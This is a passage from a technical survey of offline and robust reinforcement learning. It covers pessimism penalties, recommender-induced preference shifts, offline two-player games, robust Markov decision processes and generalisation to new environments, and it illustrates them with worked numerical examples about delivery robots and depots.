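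How much the world reacts also depends on how many agents change at once. Suppose 20 equal firms deliver in the same town and each sends 10% of its vans over the bridge, where 90% of parcels arrive on time. For each point that average use rises, congestion takes 0.75 points off that rate. The ring road stays at 60%. If one firm moves all its trips to the bridge, average use rises by 4.5 points and the bridge's rate falls only to 86.6%. If all 20 firms install the same program, the results are:

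| Bridge use at every firm | On time over the bridge | On time overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 63% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 64.5% |
| 30% | 75% | 64.5% |
| 40% | 67.5% | 63% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

An agent whose records cover only one firm's conduct cannot account for the other 19 copies. Limiting each retraining to a change of 10 points avoids the collapse in the bottom row, but not the gradual shift toward the bridge. In fresh logs, the bridge still does better than the ring road at 20%, 30% and 40%, so each retraining moves every firm another 10 points until they reach the stable point of 50%. By then, fewer parcels arrive on time than at the start. A firm could prevent this by limiting the distance from its original records instead of its latest ones, but it then couldn't adapt to changes in the world that called for different conduct.

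Small steps also rely on the reaction being smooth. For example, if all drivers change road once the forecast reaches 50%, raising it from 49% to 50% has the same effect as raising it from 0% to 100%.

### Penalising the change in people's preferences

A designer can penalise the reaction itself instead of unfamiliar actions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this for recommenders that change what their users like. They train a network on past interactions to estimate each user's preferences and predict the next choice. They then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under an undeployed recommender.

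To judge whether a change in preferences is unwanted, they compare it with a "safe" change. One candidate is no change at all, which they call very crude. Another is the change that would happen if the recommender showed items at random, which they use to approximate having no recommender. For each chosen item, the penalty takes the item's value under the induced preferences minus its value under the safe ones, then sums these differences over time. If a user comes to value an article at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.3 under the safe preferences, choosing it adds 0.6 to the penalty.

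In tests on simulated users, the network predicted preference changes almost as well as the true dynamics did. By the researchers' measure, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning was 35% worse than one that considered only the next click, which was 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. These figures depend on the simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody had measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

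A recommendation that appears a million times in the logs gets almost no pessimism penalty, but it gets a large preference penalty if it narrows users' tastes. The preference penalty relies on the user model, which may be wrong about recommendations unlike any in the logs. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders will make the model reliable enough. Without such records, a designer would need the pessimism penalty as well.

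Krueger and colleagues warn that trying to remove a learner's incentive to change people's preferences could instead give it an incentive to preserve them. People should be free to change their minds because of a good argument, but a recommender penalised for any departure from their initial preferences would gain by keeping that argument from them. Using the random recommender as the baseline reduces this problem, but still penalises some harmless changes.

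### Why records of good play are not enough in a game

In a game, the other player's behavior is part of the agent's environment. Single-policy coverage, which is enough for offline learning when an agent acts alone, is therefore not enough in games. Cui and Du (2022) prove this in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* with two games whose payoff tables differ in one cell. Row wants a high payoff, Column wants a low one, and both choose at the same time.

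| | Column plays b₁ | Column plays b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays a₁ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Row plays a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In game 1 it is a₁ against b₁, since Row would get 0 by switching and Column would concede 0.50. In game 2 it is a₂ against b₂. Suppose the records contain plenty of rounds for every pair of strategies except a₂ against b₁. The records then include the equilibrium of whichever game is being played, but they fit both equally well, so more data of the same kind would not help distinguish the games.

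A pessimistic learner playing Row would assume that the missing cell is 0 and choose a₁, which guarantees at least 0.25 against any opponent. That is the best possible guarantee in game 1, but in game 2, a₂ would have guaranteed 0.75. When an agent acts alone, missing data on other actions doesn't affect its estimate of the best action's value. In a game, a strategy is judged by its result against the opponent's best reply, so missing data on one reply can greatly lower the pessimistic estimate for the best strategy. Cui and Du prove that, whatever learner is used, the two players' gains from switching away from the strategies it produces total at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

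The data must therefore show each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the other player might do. Cui and Du call this *unilateral concentration*, because only one player departs from equilibrium at a time. They prove that a pessimistic algorithm succeeds under this condition and that no weaker one is enough. In a one-step game where each player has ten actions and the equilibrium is a single cell, the data must cover 19 of the 100 cells. Records of games between experts may not meet the condition, because experts seldom make the bad moves that the learner needs to see refuted.

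The extra data provide extra protection. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value against every opponent. A learner that has found one keeps this guarantee however the opponent's behavior changes, as long as the rules of the game stay the same.

### Opponents that depart from the records

Most recorded play does not meet that condition. In *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Guevara, Xie and Zhu (2023) trained three simulated predators offline on recordings of expert predators chasing a faster prey, then let the prey mix random moves with its expert ones. The predators' scores fell gradually as the prey's behavior moved further from the recordings, even though the random moves were not designed to exploit them.

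The proposed remedy is a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, that predicts the prey's next move from what the predators have observed and then chooses the predators' moves based on that prediction. It adapted to changed prey better than a transformer without the prediction step. It also beat two conservative offline methods in all experiments except those with recordings of random play, where one of the two, which restricts the agent to actions like those in the data, did much better. The new method learns its replies by imitating the recorded predators, so although it can recognise an unusual prey, it has no examples of the best reply to one.

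An opponent that searches for weak spots is more dangerous. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by rewarding it for winning games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its evaluations but had no access to its weights.

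The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against the program without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After blocking that trick, the researchers trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make the program much stronger than the best humans, and 72% when it examined ten million. Both adversaries lost to amateurs, so they were exploiting specific flaws rather than playing Go well.

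KataGo learned by playing against itself, without a fixed dataset or a pessimism penalty, so its defeat doesn't test pessimistic methods. Still, there is little reason to expect that a penalty would have prevented the defeat. A player can try to avoid unfamiliar positions, but the opponent makes half the moves and can steer the game towards them. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so no dataset could cover every departure from good play. Staying close to the recorded play doesn't help either, because an exact copy of the recorded player would have all of that player's weaknesses, and an opponent could practise exploiting them.

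Training KataGo on the ring attack has helped only partly. From December 2022, its developers started a small fraction of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new adversaries still beat the strongest network from the end of 2023. One of them won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It used a trick unrelated to the ring attack, getting KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This trick was less effective than the ring attack when KataGo searched more deeply.

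A defence that withstands one set of attackers may also fail against another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement learning agents against 432 versions of a learned attack. The attack tampers with what the agent observes instead of playing against it. The most damaging 5% of attackers (about 22) differed widely from one defence to the next, so evaluators have to train attackers against the specific defence they are testing.

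## How can worst-case planning cover a changed world?

A designer who expects the world to change can specify the changed worlds the agent must withstand, called the *uncertainty set*, and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them. A Markov decision process with an uncertainty set in place of a single set of transition probabilities is a *robust Markov decision process*. Because the agent has no data on the change, its protection depends on whether the set includes the real change.

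### Planning for the worst next step

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often poorly estimated. Their earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, treats planning as a game in which one player chooses the actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set to make the first player's result as bad as possible.

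The game is easy to solve if nature can choose separately for every state, action and step. The planner works backwards from the last step, as in ordinary planning, but replaces the average value of the next state with the lowest average that the set allows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · V(s′)

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the reward and U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the designer allows after action a in state s. The two lines together are the *robust Bellman equation*, and each use of the first line is a worst-case *backup*. Blanchet and colleagues credit Iyengar (2005) with first showing that planning can proceed step by step this way.

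Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a short corridor or a long one. In the records, the short corridor led to the loading bay, worth 10, on 90% of trips and to a locked door, worth 6, on the other 10%. The long corridor always led to a side entrance worth 9.3. The building also has a stairwell worth 0, where no trip from this junction has ever ended. The designer wants to withstand any change that moves at most 0.1 of the probability from one outcome to another. Leaving discounting and rewards along the way aside, the corridors have these values:

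| Corridor | As recorded | Worst case, recorded outcomes only | Worst case, any state in the building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 9.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Long | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.37 |

If the change can only make recorded outcomes more or less common, the worst case for the short corridor moves 0.1 of the probability from the loading bay to the locked door. The long corridor has a single recorded outcome, so it keeps its value and becomes the better choice. If the change can also produce new outcomes, either corridor can lead to the stairwell. This lowers the short corridor's value by 1 and the long one's by 0.93, which leaves the short one better again. The better choice therefore depends on the kind of change the set allows, even when the size of the change is the same.

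Whether a set of possible changes allows new outcomes depends on how the designer measures the size of a change. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an outcome that the old one ruled out, so a set that limits this divergence allows no new outcomes. A set that limits total variation can allow them, unless the designer excludes them.

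Researchers call a set *rectangular* if nature can choose separately for each state and action. This makes planning easy, but it also lets everything go wrong at once. Suppose a robot's route runs through ten corridors and a burst pipe can flood any one of them, cutting the chance of getting through that corridor to 90%. A rectangular set that allows each corridor to flood also allows all ten to flood together, which cuts the robot's chance of completing the route to 35%. A planner that uses this set may reject the route even though only one corridor can actually flood.

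Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that it makes no difference which player moves first. They also consider the case where nature must choose one set of probabilities and keep it. This case seems hard to solve for a fixed number of steps, but with discounting and no final step, its worst-case value is the same as when nature can change the probabilities. For the sets they recommend, which limit KL divergence, worst-case planning in that setting increases computation by a factor of only log(1/ε), where ε is the desired accuracy.

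### A confidence set shrinks, an uncertainty set does not

Ordinary offline pessimism is also a kind of worst-case planning. In the example with two routes, the robot's score of 0.755 for route A was the lowest success rate that its 900 recorded trips had not ruled out. More generally, a learner can take the *confidence set*, which is all the models of the environment that the data have not ruled out, value each policy in whichever of these models is worst for it, and choose the policy with the highest value.

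Uehara and Sun (2021) proposed a general model-based method for ordinary offline learning. Blanchet and colleagues describe that work as the closest to their own. If the uncertainty set contains only the nominal environment, Blanchet and colleagues' algorithm reduces to planning for the worst case over a confidence set.

The two worst cases have the same mathematical form, but they react differently to data. A confidence set contains the worlds that could have produced the records, so it shrinks towards the world that did. An uncertainty set contains the changes that the designer wants to withstand, and more records of the old world don't make those changes any smaller. Suppose the designer allows for a fall of 0.20 in A's success rate:

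| Recorded trips on A | Worst rate in the confidence set | Worst rate after a further fall of 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 0.755 | 0.555 |
| 90,000 | 0.795 | 0.595 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With unlimited records, the confidence set contains only the old rate of 0.80, so the learner has no protection against a change. The uncertainty set still allows a rate of 0.60. After the resurfacing the real rate was 0.30, which this uncertainty set was too small to include.

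A method called "robust" may still use a confidence set. Nilim and El Ghaoui guard against errors in estimated transition probabilities, and their main construction includes every transition model under which the recorded transitions are likely enough. The designer chooses the likelihood threshold to reach a desired level of confidence, so the set shrinks as records accumulate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* likewise uses the observed history to build a set that contains the true parameters with a probability chosen in advance. Planning with either set would protect the robot from unrepresentative records, but with a long record the robot would be as exposed to the resurfacing as it is under the ordinary penalty. Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe a set with a fixed radius around a reference distribution, which a designer could use to allow for a change.

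### Being pessimistic twice

Double pessimism, the remedy that Blanchet and colleagues propose, uses both kinds of set. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Find the model under which the recorded next states are most probable. If the number of states is finite, this model simply uses the recorded frequencies.
2. Keep every model that is close to it. The measure is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, averaged over the records, and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories. The models kept are the confidence set.
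3. Take one policy. Around each model in the confidence set, draw the uncertainty set, and find the policy's value in the worst world of that set.
4. Take the lowest of these values over all the models. This is the policy's score.
5. Score every policy in the same way and choose the one with the highest score.

The limit in step 2 applies to the average error over all the records, so the confidence set is not rectangular and the robust Bellman equation does not solve step 4 directly. The guarantee covers the amount of data the method needs but not the time the search takes.

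The guarantee follows from the same argument as for the ordinary penalty, because each score is again very probably a lower bound, this time on the policy's worst-case value. The loss in worst-case value therefore depends only on how well the data describe the places that the best robust policy visits, meaning the policy with the highest worst-case value. The theorem is

loss ≤ √C · Σₕ √Errₕ

where C measures coverage and Errₕ is the error of the worst-case predictions at step h. For finitely many states and a total variation set, Errₕ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the bound is of order

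H² · √( C · S² · A · log(nH/δ) / n )

with H steps, S states, A actions and a probability δ that the guarantee fails. Four times as many trajectories roughly halve the bound. Leaving constants and the logarithm aside, a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and C = 1 has a bound of 500/√n. The agent can lose at most 5, since each step pays at most 1, so the bound means nothing until the logs contain more than 10,000 trajectories.

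If the agent is deployed in a world within the uncertainty set, its value there is at least its score. The theorem does not bound the gap between the agent's value and that of the best policy for that world. A policy that is safe in the worst world may be far from the best in a mild one.

The data requirement is *robust partial coverage*. The logs need to cover only the best robust policy, but they have to cover it in every world of the uncertainty set:

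C = max over steps h and worlds P in the set of E_data[ ( d(π*, P) / d(β, W) )² ]

Here π* is the best robust policy, d is the occupancy at step h, and the average runs over the recorded states and actions. Suppose π* itself produced the logs, and 5% of logged trips passed through a wet junction, but 60% would in the worst world in the set. The ratio is 12 at the wet junction and 0.42 elsewhere, so C is 0.05 × 12² + 0.95 × 0.42², or about 7.4. Without the uncertainty set, C would be 1, so allowing for the change makes the bound 2.7 times as large. If no logged trip had reached the junction, C would be infinite.

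Blanchet and colleagues extend the method to games in which both the opponent and the environment may differ from those in the data. As in an ordinary game, the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every reply, but here they must do so in every world of the uncertainty set.

Shi and Chi reach a similar goal by a different route. They run the robust backup on the recorded frequencies and subtract a penalty from the result of each backup, with a size that depends on the number of records. Their uncertainty set limits KL divergence to σ. With discounting, the method needs about

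S · C_rob / ( P_min · (1 − γ)⁴ · σ² · ε² )

records to come within ε of the best robust policy. C_rob is their version of the coverage number, and P_min is the smallest positive probability of any transition that the best robust policy can experience in the old world. With γ = 0.9, σ = 1 and P_min = 0.01, and with equal coverage numbers, that is 1,000 times as many records as in the bound of Li, Shi and colleagues for ordinary offline learning.

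The factor 1/P_min appears because a KL set allows a changed world to make a rare disaster more common, so the learner has to estimate how often the disaster happened before the change. If it happened once in 100 steps, the learner needs about 100 records for it to appear even once. Shi and Chi prove that no method can avoid this factor when σ is around log(1/P_min). For very small σ, their lower bound is about the same as the number of records needed in ordinary offline learning.

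Their penalty needs a count for every state and action, so it suits small problems. Blanchet and colleagues' algorithm also covers environments with infinitely many states, including some represented by neural networks, but with a KL set its bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. For finite problems, Shi and Chi's technique removes that exponential factor but leaves the bound dependent on rare outcomes. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether any method can avoid both the exponential growth and the dependence on rare outcomes in large problems.

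### Changes that lead to unrecorded states

An uncertainty set can include worlds in which the agent reaches states missing from the data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can harm an agent that gathers its own experience in the training environment.

In one example, episodes last three steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad state. It starts in the good state and never leaves it during training. In the bad state, one of two actions returns the agent to the good state with probability p and the other does so with a lower probability q, but the agent does not know which is which. The uncertainty set allows a total variation of ρ, so it includes a world in which the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ. To do well in that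 world, the agent has to know the better action in the bad state, but it cannot learn this from any amount of training because it never visits that state.

With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, choosing the wrong action loses 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 per episode in the worst case. Since either action could be the better one, every learner loses at least 0.035 per episode on average in one of the two possible versions of the problem. This loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, reaching at least 350 after 10,000.

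Having the bad state appear very rarely in training, rather than never, doesn't help much. Lu and colleagues note that the difficulty remains if the agent slips into that state with a probability such as 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. For 30 steps, that is about once in a billion attempts.

The result applies to learning by interaction. A simulator that can start in any state removes the difficulty, as do offline data that cover the bad state. But logs in which every trip starts in the good state can't contain the bad one, whatever rule chose the actions. The coverage number C is then infinite, and the theorem for double pessimism gives no guarantee. For an icy building, a designer can add icy worlds to the uncertainty set, but the planner still won't know that route B works better on ice than route A, so a few recorded trips on ice would help more than a larger set.

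One exception is a state in which the agent's choices no longer matter. Lu and colleagues assume that the worst state has a value of zero, for instance because a robot that falls down the stairs earns nothing afterwards, so it has nothing to learn about the bottom of the stairs. They prove that under this assumption the worst case over a total variation set equals 1 − ρ times the worst case over a set that allows no new outcomes and makes none more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as in training. In the corridor example, with ρ = 0.1, the locked door's probability can rise only from 0.10 to 0.11. The short corridor is then worth 9.56, and 0.9 × 9.56 gives the 8.6 in the last column of the table.

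Under the same assumption, their algorithm needs about min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε² episodes, so a larger uncertainty set requires less data. With 100 steps and ρ = 0.1, it needs a tenth as much data as an ordinary learner. Because the agent has a 10% chance of losing all future rewards at every step of the worst world, distant rewards matter less and the agent has less to learn about them. A 2026 revision of the paper applies the method to a firm that orders stock and expects demand to shift. The assumption holds there because the firm enters an emergency state when its backlog grows too large and cannot leave it.

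Later work measures the difficulty instead of assuming it is absent. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) define the *supremal visitation ratio*, the largest factor by which the worst-case world raises the frequency of any state, at any step and under any policy. Over K episodes, their algorithm's total loss grows in proportion to the square root of the product of the ratio and K, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. If the ratio is 9, the leading term of the loss is three times what it would be at a ratio of 1.

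He et al. construct problems with A actions in which the ratio is 2²ᴬ, because one important state is extremely rare in training but common in the worst case. The total loss over K episodes is then of order 2ᴬ·√K. With ten actions, that is about 1,000·√K, so an agent needs roughly a million episodes before its average loss per episode becomes small.

*ORVIT* (2025) gives algorithms that need no assumption about the worst state. They cover sets that limit either KL divergence or chi-square divergence, which also rules out new outcomes. For chi-square sets of size σ, the algorithm needs about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples, which the paper proves is close to the minimum. For KL sets, the number of samples contains the factors 1/P_min and exp(2H²). The exponential factor is about 66 million with three steps, but it does not appear in the paper's lower bound.

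These guarantees are consistent with the hard problems of He and colleagues, which include KL and chi-square sets, because the difficulty appears in σ and P_min. Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in a million in training and the designer wants to allow for one in ten. A chi-square set must have a size of about 10,000 to include that change, and the number of samples needed grows with the size. A KL set needs a size of only about 1.1, but 1/P_min is at least a million.

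### Choosing the set, and paying for it

None of these theorems supplies the uncertainty set. A designer can avoid setting a hard limit on how far a world may diverge from the training environment, but still has to choose a number, β. He and colleagues study a version in which every world is possible, but the planner adds β times a world's divergence from the training environment to the policy's value in that world. Distant worlds are then seldom the worst. With KL divergence, the worst-case average has the simple form −β · ln E[exp(−V/β)], where E is the average over the recorded outcomes. In the corridor example, the short corridor is worth 9.52 with β = 10 and 9.01 with β = 2, while the long one is worth 9.3 in both cases. So the robot takes the short corridor with β = 10 and the long one with β = 2.

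The size of the set is a trade-off even when a robot has some records from its own environment. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a policy on a few records from the environment where the robot will work and many from a different one, such as an imperfect simulator. They use the ordinary backup for records from the robot's environment. For records from the other environment, they replace the value of the next state with the lowest value of any state within distance ε of it.

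If ε is large enough to include every next state the real robot could reach, the estimates for simulated records don't exceed the best value the robot could achieve with recorded actions. They can fall short of it by up to 2γεK/(1 − γ), where K limits how fast values change between neighbouring states. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and K = 1, the shortfall can be up to 19.8.

The same allowance protects the robot when its parts wear out later, as long as the wear keeps the next state within ε of the simulated one. A poor simulator uses up much of this allowance, so the designer needs a larger ε for the same protection, which makes the estimates more conservative.

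To avoid a fixed ε, Qiao and colleagues train several models on the robot's own records and use the lowest value among their predictions. This makes the method less conservative. But models trained on more records of the same robot usually agree more closely, so the range of predictions, like a confidence set, probably narrows as records accumulate and leaves less protection against later wear.

In the example with two routes, a larger pessimism penalty would not have moved the robot off the resurfaced route A. A well-chosen uncertainty set can do so by subtracting from each route's score the largest loss that the designer thinks possible on that route.

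| Allowed loss on A | Allowed loss on B | Score of A | Score of B | Route taken | Success without resurfacing | Success after resurfacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.755 | 0.32 | A | 80% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.555 | 0.12 | A | 80% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.255 | 0.22 | A | 80% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.155 | 0.22 | B | 50% | 50% |

The robot switches routes only if the allowance on A exceeds the allowance on B by more than 0.435, so an equal allowance of any size on both routes does not change its choice.

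An allowance of 0.50 on A and 0.10 on B covers the change that happens, and A's score of 0.255 is a correct lower bound on its new success rate of 0.30. The robot still takes A, because B has only four recorded trips and so its ordinary penalty is large. More records of B from before the change would help, because B itself doesn't change. If B had 400 recorded trips with 50% success, its score after the allowance would be 0.33, and the robot would switch to it.

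With allowances of 0.60 and 0.10, the robot takes B and delivers 50% of its parcels whether or not the floor is resurfaced. With A, it would deliver 30% after resurfacing and 80% otherwise, so B delivers more on average only if the chance of resurfacing is above 60%. If the chance is 20%, always taking A delivers 70% of the parcels on average, and always taking B delivers 50%.

Worst-case planning ignores how likely each change is. It sends the robot along B whether the resurfacing is almost certain or very unlikely, as long as the set of possible changes includes it. A designer who knows the probability of each change can plan for the average outcome instead. Worst-case planning is more useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities, or when failure would be so bad that a worse average outcome is acceptable.

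The protection comes from knowing what may change, in this case that A's success rate could fall much more than B's. The robot's logs only show how often each route worked on the old floor, but a maintenance schedule could show which floor the building's managers will resurface next. If the designer misread the schedule and allowed for a drop of 0.60 on B and 0.10 on A, the same calculation would keep the robot on A, and it would deliver 30% of its parcels after the resurfacing.

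## How do pessimistic agents perform in changed environments?

Worst-case planning relies on a designer to say what may change. Records from many environments can provide some of that knowledge. If a courier firm has logs from fifty towns, the differences between those towns show what a fifty-first might be like, and a policy that does well in most of the fifty has a fair chance of doing well there. Moving to the new town is still an exogenous shift, but the logs cover similar towns.

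Other tests change the physics, sensors or timing of a single recorded environment, so the records give no hint of the change.

### New levels of a familiar game

Most early studies of offline learning tested an agent in the environment that had produced its data. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) instead tested agents on levels and tasks that were not in their training data. It used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels, and WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products. In WebShop, the agent reads a request, such as one for white waterproof Bluetooth speakers under 50 dollars, and has to find and buy the item.

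For each Procgen game, the agents learned from recordings of 200 levels, with 50 more levels for tuning and another 100 for testing. WebShop used 398 instructions for training, 54 for tuning and 500 for testing. A new Procgen level changes the starting state and the dynamics, while a new WebShop instruction changes the starting state and the reward but not the dynamics.

Imitation, the simplest method in the comparison, ignores rewards and trains a network to repeat the recorded action in each recorded situation. The comparison also included three methods that learn values cautiously from recorded rewards (BCQ, CQL and IQL) and two transformers that choose an action from a sequence of earlier steps.

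Trained on a million recorded steps of expert play, imitation beat every other offline method on both the training levels and new ones. The transformers came close to imitation on the training levels but fell well behind on new levels. No offline method matched PPO, which had learned by playing.

Expert recordings favour imitation, since nearly every recorded action is worth copying. Another dataset therefore combined equal amounts of expert play and play from an earlier version of the expert that scored half as much, so the average return was about three quarters of the expert's. Imitation still did best on new levels, even though rewards should help with such data by showing which recorded actions were good. Imitation also came first on WebShop with human demonstrations, where it was compared only with CQL and BCQ.

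To check that they had implemented the methods correctly, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested agents on a single level. On mixed data, the value-based methods matched or beat imitation in most games, as other researchers had found. So these methods fell behind in the main experiment because of the variety of levels.

Even so, the new levels explain only part of the deficit. On mixed data, every method's performance fell by about the same amount from the training levels to the new ones, so the value-based methods were already behind on the training levels. Mediratta and colleagues note that learning to solve all the training levels is hard in such games and that existing algorithms tend to underfit rather than overfit them.

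### Why pooled records mislead a value-based learner

One theoretical reason is the result by Wang and colleagues that unlabelled records from several environments look like records of a single average one. The following rewards and records reproduce the outcome of their example, in which the learner's choice earns 0 across both environments and the action it avoids earns 0.5:

| Action | Reward in first environment | Share of its records | Reward in second environment | Share of its records | Average in pooled records | True average |
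| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1 | 95% | −1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 5% | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | −1 | 0% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The people who collected the data knew their own environments, so they nearly always went left in the first and always went right in the second. The records therefore don't include the loss of 1 for going left in the second environment, and both actions appear to always earn 1. The better the collectors know their own environment, the less information their records contain about how badly their habits would do elsewhere.

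The pessimism penalty does not help, because the data has plenty of records of both the left and right actions. The penalty falls mainly on the middle action, which is the best choice for an agent that cannot tell which environment it is in.

Labels on the records correct the learner's forecast but do not yet improve its decision. Suppose the learner scores each action separately in each environment and gives an unrecorded action the lowest possible reward, −1. Left then scores 1 in the first environment and −1 in the second, for an average of 0. Right also averages 0, and the middle action averages −0.5. The learner still goes left or right and earns 0, though it now expects 0 instead of 1. To find the better action, it needs records of the middle action from the second environment. With enough of them, the middle action's score would approach 0.5.

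Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation generalises better because it converges to the teacher's policy, whatever the environment. Their example does not illustrate this, because a copy of the pooled records would choose left 47.5% of the time, the middle 2.5% and right 50%, and would earn 0.0125. Imitation does well when the teacher's behaviour works across environments, as a game-playing agent's may if it reads each level from the screen, and badly when each teacher has learned the peculiarities of one environment.

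The example is also more extreme than a video game, because its two environments look identical to the agent, while the image of a Procgen level gives at least some clue to which level it is. Averaging over environments probably causes part of the value-based methods' trouble, and ordinary difficulties in training a network on 200 levels probably cause the rest.

### How many environments, and how many records of each

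If the records do carry labels, pessimism can support generalisation. One of the two algorithms that Wang and colleagues propose computes a penalised value for each candidate policy in each recorded environment, using only that environment's records, and picks the policy with the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss satisfies

loss ≤ 7 · √( 2·log(6N/δ) / n ) + (2/n) · Σᵢ Σₕ Eᵢ[ Γᵢₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

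The loss is the gap in average value, over the whole family of environments, between the learned policy and the policy with the best average. The number of recorded environments is n, and N measures the size of the set of candidate policies. Γᵢₕ is the penalty in environment i at step h, and Eᵢ averages over the best policy's path in that environment.

The second term is Jin and colleagues' bound, averaged over the recorded environments. It shrinks with more records of the best policy's path in each environment. The first term arises because a limited sample of environments may misrepresent the family. It doesn't depend on coverage and shrinks only with more environments, in proportion to 1/√n.

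The first term can be large. For values between 0 and 1, a thousand candidate policies and δ = 0.1, it is 32.8/√n, where n is the number of environments. With 200 environments it is 2.3, too large to guarantee anything, and it drops to 0.1 only at about 108,000. The theorem is more useful for showing that more environments help, which agrees with the results of Mediratta and colleagues. They raised the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000 and found that greater diversity improved performance on new levels, but adding records without adding diversity did not.

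For a fixed budget of records, the theory implies a compromise. If the data collectors explore each environment well, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded trips in each environment. With a million trips in all, and leaving constants aside, the two parts are:

| Environments | Trips in each | Part due to few environments | Part due to few trips | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
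| 200 | 5,000 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.316 | 0.319 |

The last row looks bad because the algorithm learns about each environment only from that environment's records. A neural network shared across levels can apply what it learned on one level to another, so limited records of each level should hurt it less than the table suggests. The algorithm also needs a separate value estimate for every environment, which is unwieldy. The second algorithm avoids this by going through the environments one at a time and adjusting a policy slightly after each. Its bound has the same two parts.

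The theorem also assumes that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it guarantees nothing about a town in winter if the logs come from fifty towns in summer. Its guarantee covers only average performance across environments. A policy that always succeeds in nine towns and always fails in the tenth averages 0.9, but a planner that guards against the worst case would value it at 0.

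### Uneven pessimism does more harm than heavy pessimism

In the experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues with the simulated arm, very large pessimism did no harm when it was the same in all four training positions, but it did when it differed between them. This suggests that uneven pessimism, rather than too much pessimism, can make a learner do badly in new environments.

Uneven records can cause this in offline learning. In an invented example, a firm has three depots with the same layout. In each, the first route works on 80% of trips and the second on 60%, and the penalty is 1.36/√n as before. In depots A and B, the logs contain 900 trips on each route. In depot C, they contain 900 on the second route and only 25 on the first.

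| Records | Score of first route | Score of second route | Route taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depots A and B: 900 trips on each | 0.755 | 0.555 | First |
| Depot C: 25 on first, 900 on second | 0.528 | 0.555 | Second |
| If every depot had 25 on each | 0.528 | 0.328 | First |

A network trained on the scores from the first two rows has to learn a difference between depot C and the others that does not exist in the world, so it may take the worse route in a fourth depot that looks a little like C. If every depot had only 25 trips on each route, the penalties would be larger but equal, and the learner would take the better route in all of them.

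Weltevrede and colleagues compared ways of using rotated copies of the arm's recordings to even out the pessimism. The usual approach adds the copies to the dataset and leaves training unchanged. With both IQL and CQL, performance in new positions improved more when the researchers instead used the copies in the extra training term, applied when the learner turns values into a policy.

Their theorems assume that the learner already acts optimally in the training environments, so any shortfall in new ones is a failure to generalise. The value-based learners in the Procgen experiments did not meet this condition, because they also performed worse on the training levels. The arm experiment therefore does not establish how much uneven pessimism contributed to the Procgen results.

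### When offline learners beat imitation

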